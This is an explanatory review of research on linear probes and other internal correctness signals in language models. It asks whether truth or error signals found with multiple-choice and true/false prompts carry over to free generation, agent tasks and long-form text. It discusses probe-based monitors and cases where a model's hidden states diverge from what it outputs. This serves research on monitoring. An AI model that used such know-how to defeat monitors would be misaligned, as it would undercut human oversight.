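# Whether internal correctness signals found in multiple-choice settings survive in free generation

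## What is an internal correctness signal, and what would it mean for one to survive?

While a language model processes text, it computes many numbers that never appear in its output. An internal correctness signal is information in those numbers that predicts whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own answer is right. Researchers look for such signals because a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one. If the numbers differ between right and wrong answers, a monitor that needs little compute could use them to flag mistakes as the model makes them.

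Much of the early evidence comes from fixed formats, which are prompts that limit the answer to given options, such as A to D, true/false or yes/no. Most everyday use is free generation, in which the model words its own output, whether that is a one-line reply, a long report or a series of actions on a computer. Whether signals found in fixed formats survive in free generation depends a good deal on what "survive" means and on what the signal was thought to indicate.

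### Hidden states and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Laguna-XS.2, an open model, has 40 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. A 500-token answer therefore produces 20,000 hidden states, and any of them might carry the signal.

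After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into output probabilities, picks the next token, appends it and repeats the process. These probabilities are already a rough measure of confidence, so researchers must take them into account when making any claim about hidden states.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a hidden state. The standard form is

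p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

To train a correctness probe, researchers run the model on many questions and save the hidden state at one chosen token and layer. They label each saved vector 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, then adjust w and b, but not the language model, until p is close to the labels. They test the probe on examples kept out of training. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. The options of a multiple-choice question are not independent of each other, so Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, kept each question's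 options together on the same side of the split.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method. It sets w to the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for questions it got wrong. As few as 160 labelled questions gave a robust result. Researchers keep probes this simple because an expressive probe can learn the task itself, as *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) notes. The probe's success is then little evidence of what the language model had computed.

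*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation for why a single direction would track truth. In its toy setting with a one-layer model, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so a model that separates true from false predicts the following text better. Ravfogel and colleagues also found a pattern consistent with this in pretrained language models.

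### Scoring a probe

The usual score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

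AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83. Nobody has to choose a cut-off between "right" and "wrong", but AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between stated or computed confidence and the share of answers that are right. A detector that gives 0.51 to every right answer and 0.50 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its scores are useless as probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured calibration separately in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by sorting predictions into ten equally filled bins and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers. The right and wrong answers that AUROC compares may also come from different questions, in which case a high score can reflect only an ability to tell hard questions from easy ones.

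### Three things that people call "knowing"

Papers in this area often say that a model "knows" something. They can mean at least three different things.

An internal correctness signal can be about whether a statement in the prompt is true. Marks and Tegmark fed LLaMA-2 models sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and read the hidden state at the closing full stop, without having the model answer a question. Their appendix explicitly excludes question answering, since under their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also worried that a probe might detect likely text instead of true text. In statements that place a city in a country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. In the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, and probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance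 on datasets of that sort. This is decent evidence that the signal is more than plausibility, but *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) still lists coherence and likelihood as things a truth probe might be tracking.

The term can also refer to a signal of whether the model's finished answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was correct, called P(True). They describe this as a question about the world, because the answer came from the model but its validity is an external fact. Probes can estimate the same thing from hidden states in or after the answer.

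People also say that a model "knows" an answer it has not yet given. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that they would answer a given question correctly, without showing them a proposed answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues made a similar prediction from hidden states at the last token of the question. These predictions seem to reflect what the model knows, though Kadavath and colleagues concede that a predictor could instead learn how hard the question is in general.

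The last two meanings differ when a model samples its answers. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question may get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The hidden state at the end of the question is identical both times, so a probe that reads there cannot distinguish the two attempts, though one that reads at the answer might. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, make this objection to reading at the end of the prompt.

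When a model judges someone else's work, "correct" can describe either the work or the model's judgment. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes probes that read the last token of a prompt asking a model to assess a program, with one label for whether the program is correct and another for whether the model's verdict is correct. If the model calls a faulty program faulty, the program label is 0 and the verdict label is 1 for the same hidden state. For multiple choice, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the option a model selects and the correct option as separate targets. These are the same whenever the model is right, so on easy questions a probe for the model's choice can be mistaken for a probe for the correct answer.

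### One question in five formats

Take a single fact, the capital of Australia, and move it from the most restricted format to the least.

| Format | Example | Where a probe can read | Who supplies the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | The full stop | Whoever built the dataset |
| Multiple choice | "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Perth (D) Hobart. Answer: (" | The line break after each option, or the final bracket | The answer key |
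| Short free answer | "The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland city." | The end of the question, the word "Canberra", or the last token | A comparison with a reference answer, by fixed rules or by another model |
| Biography | A life of the architect Walter Burley Griffin that mentions his design for Canberra, the new capital | Every token, as the model writes | A model with web search, which checks each name, date and place |
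| Agent task | Repair a travel website that lists Sydney as the capital | The last token written after a set number of turns | Software tests, run on the finished work |

It gets harder to decide where to look for the signal as we move down the table. Even in multiple choice, it matters where in the prompt we look. Wong and colleagues found that the position of the winning option became readable right after the model had processed the last option, while its letter became readable only near the point of answering. They separated the two by reassigning the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Multiple-choice prompts all have the same few places to check, but in a free answer someone first has to find the part that determines whether it is correct. Orgad and colleagues define the "exact answer tokens" as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, and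 in practice they use another language model to locate them.

Long text has no single answer to find, so *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the probe formula to every token and uses the highest score within a name, date or citation as the score for the whole item.

Labels are also less reliable in free generation than in multiple choice, where the answer key is close to beyond dispute. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label answers, and a human checker agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. A probe trained and graded on such labels can look worse than it is, or can learn the labeller's biases. Labels for agents are also coarse. In *Disentangling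 Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) read hidden states after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 of attempts to fix real software bugs, but each attempt has a single label, success or failure, so a sound first step counts as part of a failure if the run later goes wrong.

Using the same questions in both settings does not fix this. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, has multiple-choice and free-generation versions. One of its multiple-choice modes treats the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer and measures accuracy. For free generation, fine-tuned judge models commonly rate answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) points out that these ratings are not accuracy. If a probe does worse on the free-generation version, the signal may have weakened,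 or the label may mean something different.

### Three tests of survival

"Survives" can mean three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

A probe transfers if it still works in the new format. To test this, researchers keep w and b fixed, apply them to hidden states from the new format, and check whether right answers still score higher than wrong ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which probes trained on plain factual statements were applied to multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

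Relearning means that a new probe works on the new format when trained on labelled examples from it. This shows that the information is present in some linear form, though not necessarily the same one as in the old format.

Added value means that the probe beats what one can get without hidden states: from the wording of the question, the visible answer, the output probabilities, or simply asking the model how sure it is. Garg gives this a scale. Call the best score from a chosen set of simple inputs the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

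U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the number comparisons in Marks and Tegmark's data ("x is larger than y"), a classifier that saw only fragments of the text reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe has almost no room to improve on it. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the published probes. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

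A signal that passes the transfer test will almost certainly pass the relearning test. If the old direction still ranks right answers above wrong ones, then a working direction exists in the new format, and training on enough labelled data should find one at least as good. But a signal can pass relearning and fail transfer, because the new format may encode the information along a different w. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long text worked well on long text, and better than probes trained on short answers.

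Whether a signal transfers can also depend on the layer and the measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a probe trained on raw statements kept an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B when the same kind of statement appeared in a chat format. At layers 24 to 30, it fell to chance. Because AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked, a probe can transfer by that measure and still fail to flag wrong answers at a fixed cut-off. For example, if every answer in the new format scores between 0.6 and 0.9, a cut-off of 0.5 passes them all.

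Neither of these tests shows whether a probe adds anything beyond simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues tried probes across ten datasets and found that most scores exceeded 0.5, which suggests transfer, but the probes rarely beat a detector that used only output logits. Which method does better can also depend on the test data. For Llama 3.1 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, after training both on trivia questions. The text classifier scored higher on new questions from the same trivia dataset (0.852 to 0.804), but the probe scored higher on a dataset that neither had trained on, which asked which country a city belongs to (0.732 to 0.663).

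How much hidden states add also depends on the strength of the baseline they are compared with. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests, against 0.657 from prompt length, a clear gain over a weak baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also tested a stronger baseline. Among responses that had stated no answer 48 tokens into the reasoning, hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text did about as well as the hidden states across questions.

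## What did experiments with fixed answer formats find?

The idea that language models can detect their own errors comes largely from five sets of experiments published in 2022 and 2023. The models were small by today's standards, and other researchers soon disputed some of the results. How far each result applies to free generation depends on the answer format and on who wrote the answers.

### Confidence in options and in the model's own answers

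Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic began with output probabilities. They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:". They treated the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option, and used the answer key to label the option right or wrong. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the biggest models were well calibrated, meaning that options with a probability of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time.

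Calibration depended on the answer format. It got worse when the model had to write out the text of its chosen option instead of a letter. When "none of the above" replaced the last option, calibration also got worse and accuracy fell sharply. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model given concrete options only needs to weigh them against each other, not judge whether any one of them is right. In free generation there are no listed alternatives to compare, so good calibration on lettered options is weak evidence of good calibration there.

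They therefore showed the model a question with one proposed answer and had it choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. They then used answers that the model had written itself, to trivia questions, sums, school maths problems and programming tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability the model gave to "True", mostly stayed close to 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, though less for long answers than for short ones. With these aids, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the average answer.

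In these results, models of all sizes were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. If a model can spot others' mistakes more easily than its own, any fixed-format test with pre-written wrong options will overstate how well the model can check its own answers.

P(True) extends to free answers, but the model still judges them by choosing between two letters. That judgement comes from the output, so the experiment leaves open what hidden states might add. P(IK), the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, is closer to a probe. To obtain it, Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output computed at the end of the question. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, so a question with 20 right answers contributed 20 positive examples and 10 negative ones. They trained the whole model along with the new output, so a high score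 doesn't show that the information was in the model in a readable form before this training.

They tested the largest P(IK) model on tasks outside its training data. The scores are AUROCs:

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
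| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone gave rankings that were better than chance on every task, though sometimes not by much. It hurt calibration more than ranking. On LAMBADA, for example, the trivia-trained model gave almost every question a low score.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data to check whether P(IK) only measured question difficulty. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are small enough that general difficulty could explain much of its success.

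### Finding truth in hidden states, with and without labels

Later in 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in the hidden states of unmodified models. They used no labels because they worried that people cannot label answers they cannot check.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs of texts. For the question "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS takes the hidden state at the last token of each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply learn which word came last. A linear probe turns the two states into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average over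 all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises that. The loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when they are 0.9 and 0.2.

The formula does not include the correct answer, and it does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, so accuracy could never fall below 50%.

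They tested six models on ten datasets, each converted into a choice between two labels. Some datasets had yes/no questions about a passage, and others asked for the topic of a text or whether a film review was positive. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of these datasets. The models' own output probabilities, corrected for a bias towards one of the labels, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. GPT-J, the only one of the six with the decoder-only design that most chatbots now use, reached 61.7%.

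Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the paper's best evidence that what a model "knows" can differ from what it outputs, but it comes from a single model because the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the others. The researchers also wrote both texts in every pair, so the experiment could not show whether CCS works on answers a model words itself.

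Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labeled data and used whole statements. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with a number from another row makes it false. They trained a small neural network, which is more expressive than a linear probe, on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7B and 83% on LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with representations from BERT, an older language model.

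They also ran a small test on free text. They gave OPT-6.7B a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and kept the 245 results that made a factual claim. Three people judged just under half of these to be true. The classifier had been trained only on the ready-made statements. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 60% at the 20th of 32 layers, previously the best layer. At the 28th layer, accuracy hardly changed, from 65% to 64%, and the AUROC was 0.76.

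The cut-off caused much of the trouble, because at 0.5 the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, around 0.88, accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to 71% at the 28th layer. At that layer, then, the classifier still ranked the model's own sentences reasonably well but needed a new cut-off. Some of the labels were also debatable. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. This early result is fairly encouraging, but it covers only single sentences. Azaria and Mitchell warn that in a longer response, the hidden states would mix information from correct and incorrect statements.

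Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and tested whether one straight line through the hidden states could separate true from false across unrelated topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2, it often could. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter version generalised less well. The probes' training statements followed fixed templates, and Marks and Tegmark chose ones whose truth or falsity the models had very likely learned. They also tested the probes on more varied statements from earlier work, some of them ambiguous or malformed. None of the statements were the tested models' own answers, so the results provide little evidence about the mistakes a model makes when generating its own text.

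### From reading the signal to changing it

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by changing the model's hidden states and checking whether its output changed. Their prompts gave two Spanish vocabulary statements, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third for the model to judge. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's preference for TRUE moved towards its usual level for true statements. A score of 0 means the preference didn't move, and 1 means it reached that level.

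In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction computed from the average hidden states of true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52 with the same training data, though both probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. A probe's high accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model relies on what the probe has found. The output in these tests was still one of two words.

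In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did let the model write its own answers, and shifted its activations in a "true" direction as it wrote. They found this direction using *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. When the benchmark came out, people answered truthfully 94% of the time and the best model 58%, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

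Each question comes with several true and false reference answers. Li and colleagues split these into 5,918 question-answer pairs, labelled true or false, and ran LLaMA-7B over each pair. At the last token they recorded the output of every attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. They trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and ranked the heads by accuracy on the rest. Many were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the top 48. For each of these heads, as the model wrote each new token, they changed the head's output a to

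a + α·σ·θ

where θ is the direction from the average output for false pairs to the average for true ones, σ is how much outputs normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push.

They then used both of the benchmark's scoring modes. In multiple-choice mode, the model writes nothing and succeeds if it gives a true reference answer the highest probability. In generation mode, two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the model's answers. The main generation score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because uninformative answers such as "I have no comment" count as truthful. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The results below are percentages before and after the intervention, on questions not used to find the directions.

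| Model | Generation: truthful | Generation: truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Free answers improved far more than multiple-choice answers did, whereas a signal that existed only in fixed formats would be expected to have the opposite effect. Evasive answers explain part of this for Vicuna, whose informativeness, calculated by dividing one generation score by the other, fell from about 93% to 84%. Alpaca's stayed above 97%, so its gain is mostly real. A push in a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's truthfulness by less than one point, so the choice of direction mattered.

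The two modes also measure different things. A push can change which answer the model writes without making it rank a true reference answer above all the false ones, whose wording is fixed. The same push can therefore produce a small gain in one mode and a large gain in the other.

Li and colleagues tested free answers only on TruthfulQA questions. On other datasets, they again compared the probabilities of given answers. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These tests left open whether the same push would make free answers to those questions more accurate.

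### What were the probes reading?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised the first serious objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got good results on the original statements, including 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. Then they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On the negated facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

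An accuracy of 37% is still informative, because reversing every verdict would give 63%. The classifier seems to have responded to whether the things in a sentence belong together, and largely ignored the "not". Marks and Tegmark suggested that models represent such a feature, which they call "close association". They found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. The two directions lined up only in later layers. They therefore recommended training on statements together with their opposites.

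*Probing the Geometry of Truth* instead attributes the failure more to the language model than to the probe. It trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, for six topics and eight models. The probes failed on every topic for both versions of Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five for Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six for its instruction-trained version. The kind of probe made almost no difference from Llama 2 13B's chat version upwards.

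The trend is convincing, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, so a probe only slightly better than guessing would pass. The result suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's finding reflects a weakness of less capable models, but it does not directly explain the finding because LLaMA 30B was not among the eight models. Changes in wording other than negation could also matter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier on altered versions of statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

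Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation, a simpler format than most of the pairs Burns and colleagues had used. The loss was low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. It had learned to detect "not", despite the subtraction step meant to prevent this.

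Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot rule out probes that track something other than truth. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for even letter counts can therefore achieve the same loss as a perfect probe for truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

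In their experiments, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was harder to produce in an instruction-trained model, where Alice had to repeat her opinion emphatically before the effect was similarly clear.

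The subtraction step in CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is their wording. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature is not necessarily knowledge.

Labels solve this problem, since a probe that detects "Banana" would score badly against an answer key. They don't rule out features that nearly always coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, among them "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". A probe for either would have scored well on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, because researchers can only label what they can verify. It would differ from a probe for truth on questions where common belief is wrong or nobody has checked the answer.

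## What does a fixed answer format add to the measurement?

The experiments so far measured what a model had worked out together with how well it handled the answer format. A multiple-choice or yes/no prompt shows the model the right answer, limits its reply to one token, and makes it use letters or words that it may favour regardless of the question. It also lets the model get some answers right by guessing. These effects can raise or lower a probe's score, so a difference between a fixed format and free generation is hard to interpret until we know how much of it the format caused.

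### Recognising an answer among the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions with four options each, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a version with ten options, it scored 41%, against 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which probably made them easier to spot. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, the model scored 83%.

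This shows that right and wrong options differ in their wording, but not that models normally use the difference. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But a probe is also a trained classifier. If researchers train one on the hidden state at the end of each option, it can learn the same differences in wording, because they help predict which options are marked correct. Testing the probe on new questions from the same benchmark doesn't help much, because the same differences appear throughout the benchmark.

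Options also make the task easier, because the model only has to compare them. Chandak and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice and free-answer results on the same hard maths problems, where a program can check free answers by fixed rules. Agreement between the two sets of results, measured by Scott's π, was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right in multiple choice and wrong in its free answer.

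π rose to 0.43 when the model judged each option separately as true or false. It fell to 0.07, almost no agreement, when the answer was taken to be the option the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice mode scores answers in much the same way as this second method, so it may be a similarly poor guide to free answers, though maths problems are quite different from the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests.

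### One token for the whole answer

Researchers often score multiple choice by taking the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this letter with the answer that six chat models went on to write. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter, Llama 2 7B Chat's most likely letter differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by the first token and 41.0% by the written answer. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the mismatch fell to 13.2%, and the two accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

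On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for the 7B model reached 66.2%, partly because it often declined to answer. When the prompt included a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B Chat's most likely first token was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers were more robust than first-token choices to changes in the prompt.

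This can give a probe the wrong labels. Suppose we read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and label it by whether the most likely answer letter is correct. If the model then opens with "Sure" and argues for a different option, the label describes an answer the model never gave. The mismatch shrank as models grew, so it should matter less with current large models than it did in 2024.

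### Favourite letters and the step from content to letter

Even when the letter and the text agree, the letter itself may influence the choice. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B's accuracy, normally 53.1%, rose to 68.2% when the answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D.

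A model that chooses A too often could favour the letter itself or whichever option comes first. To separate the two explanations, Zheng and colleagues computed GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy separately for questions whose answer was A, B, C and D, and used the standard deviation of the four figures as a measure of bias. The standard deviation was 5.5 points in the ordinary format and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters over the options, so that A could appear anywhere in the list. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and the model had to write out the option it chose. Most of the bias in that model therefore came from the letters. In LLaMA-30B and some other models, a good deal of bias remained without them.

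The preferred answer position also differs between models. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and LLaMA models favoured the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last, so no single correction will work for all of them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the right answer on English MMLU questions.

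| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The bias is now modest in large models, at least in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points with step-by-step reasoning. But many probing experiments use small open models and read the hidden state just before a direct answer, and the bias is largest under those conditions.

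A model that has settled on an option must still find the matching letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) used an artificial task to separate this skill from knowledge of the subject, since a model can fail a question for lack of either. Wong and colleagues found that the winning position becomes readable before its letter. They also trained a probe, which reads the line break after each option, to pick out the winning option on school science questions. They then applied it unchanged to prompts such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", where the model only has to copy a word. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in the middle and late layers of both models they tested.

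This transfer within one format is impressive, but it makes explanations in terms of truth less plausible. A direction that works equally well for science facts and for copying a colour seems closer to representing "this option wins" than "this is true", and free generation has no list of options.

Hidden states can also contain very different information at different tokens. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models answered either with a letter from A to D or in free text. Linear probes on features of the hidden states detected emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 while the model was reading the description. At the last token before a letter answer, the AUROC was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for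 Qwen3-8B.

This loss also occurred without letters, since the last token before a free-text answer gave much the same figures (0.88, 0.80 and 0.49). The two formats matched at the description because it came before the instruction about letters, so the model processed it identically in both cases. Reassigning the letters improved accuracy for Gemma 3 4B. It was right on 55.0% of cases with the original assignment and on 69.8% averaged over all the other assignments, close to its 71.7% in free text. The larger Gemma model and Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the reassignment.

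### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 40. About 10 of the guesses will be right, so it scores 70%. Now take a perfect detector of knowledge, which gives a score of 1 to every question the model knows and 0 to every question it doesn't. AUROC counts a tie as half. The 60 known answers beat all 30 wrong answers, while the 10 lucky ones tie with them:

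AUROC = (60 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 70 ≈ 0.93

The detector has made no mistakes about what the model knows. It falls short of 1.0 because a seventh of the right answers are luck. If L is the share of right answers that are lucky, the general formula is

AUROC = 1 − L/2

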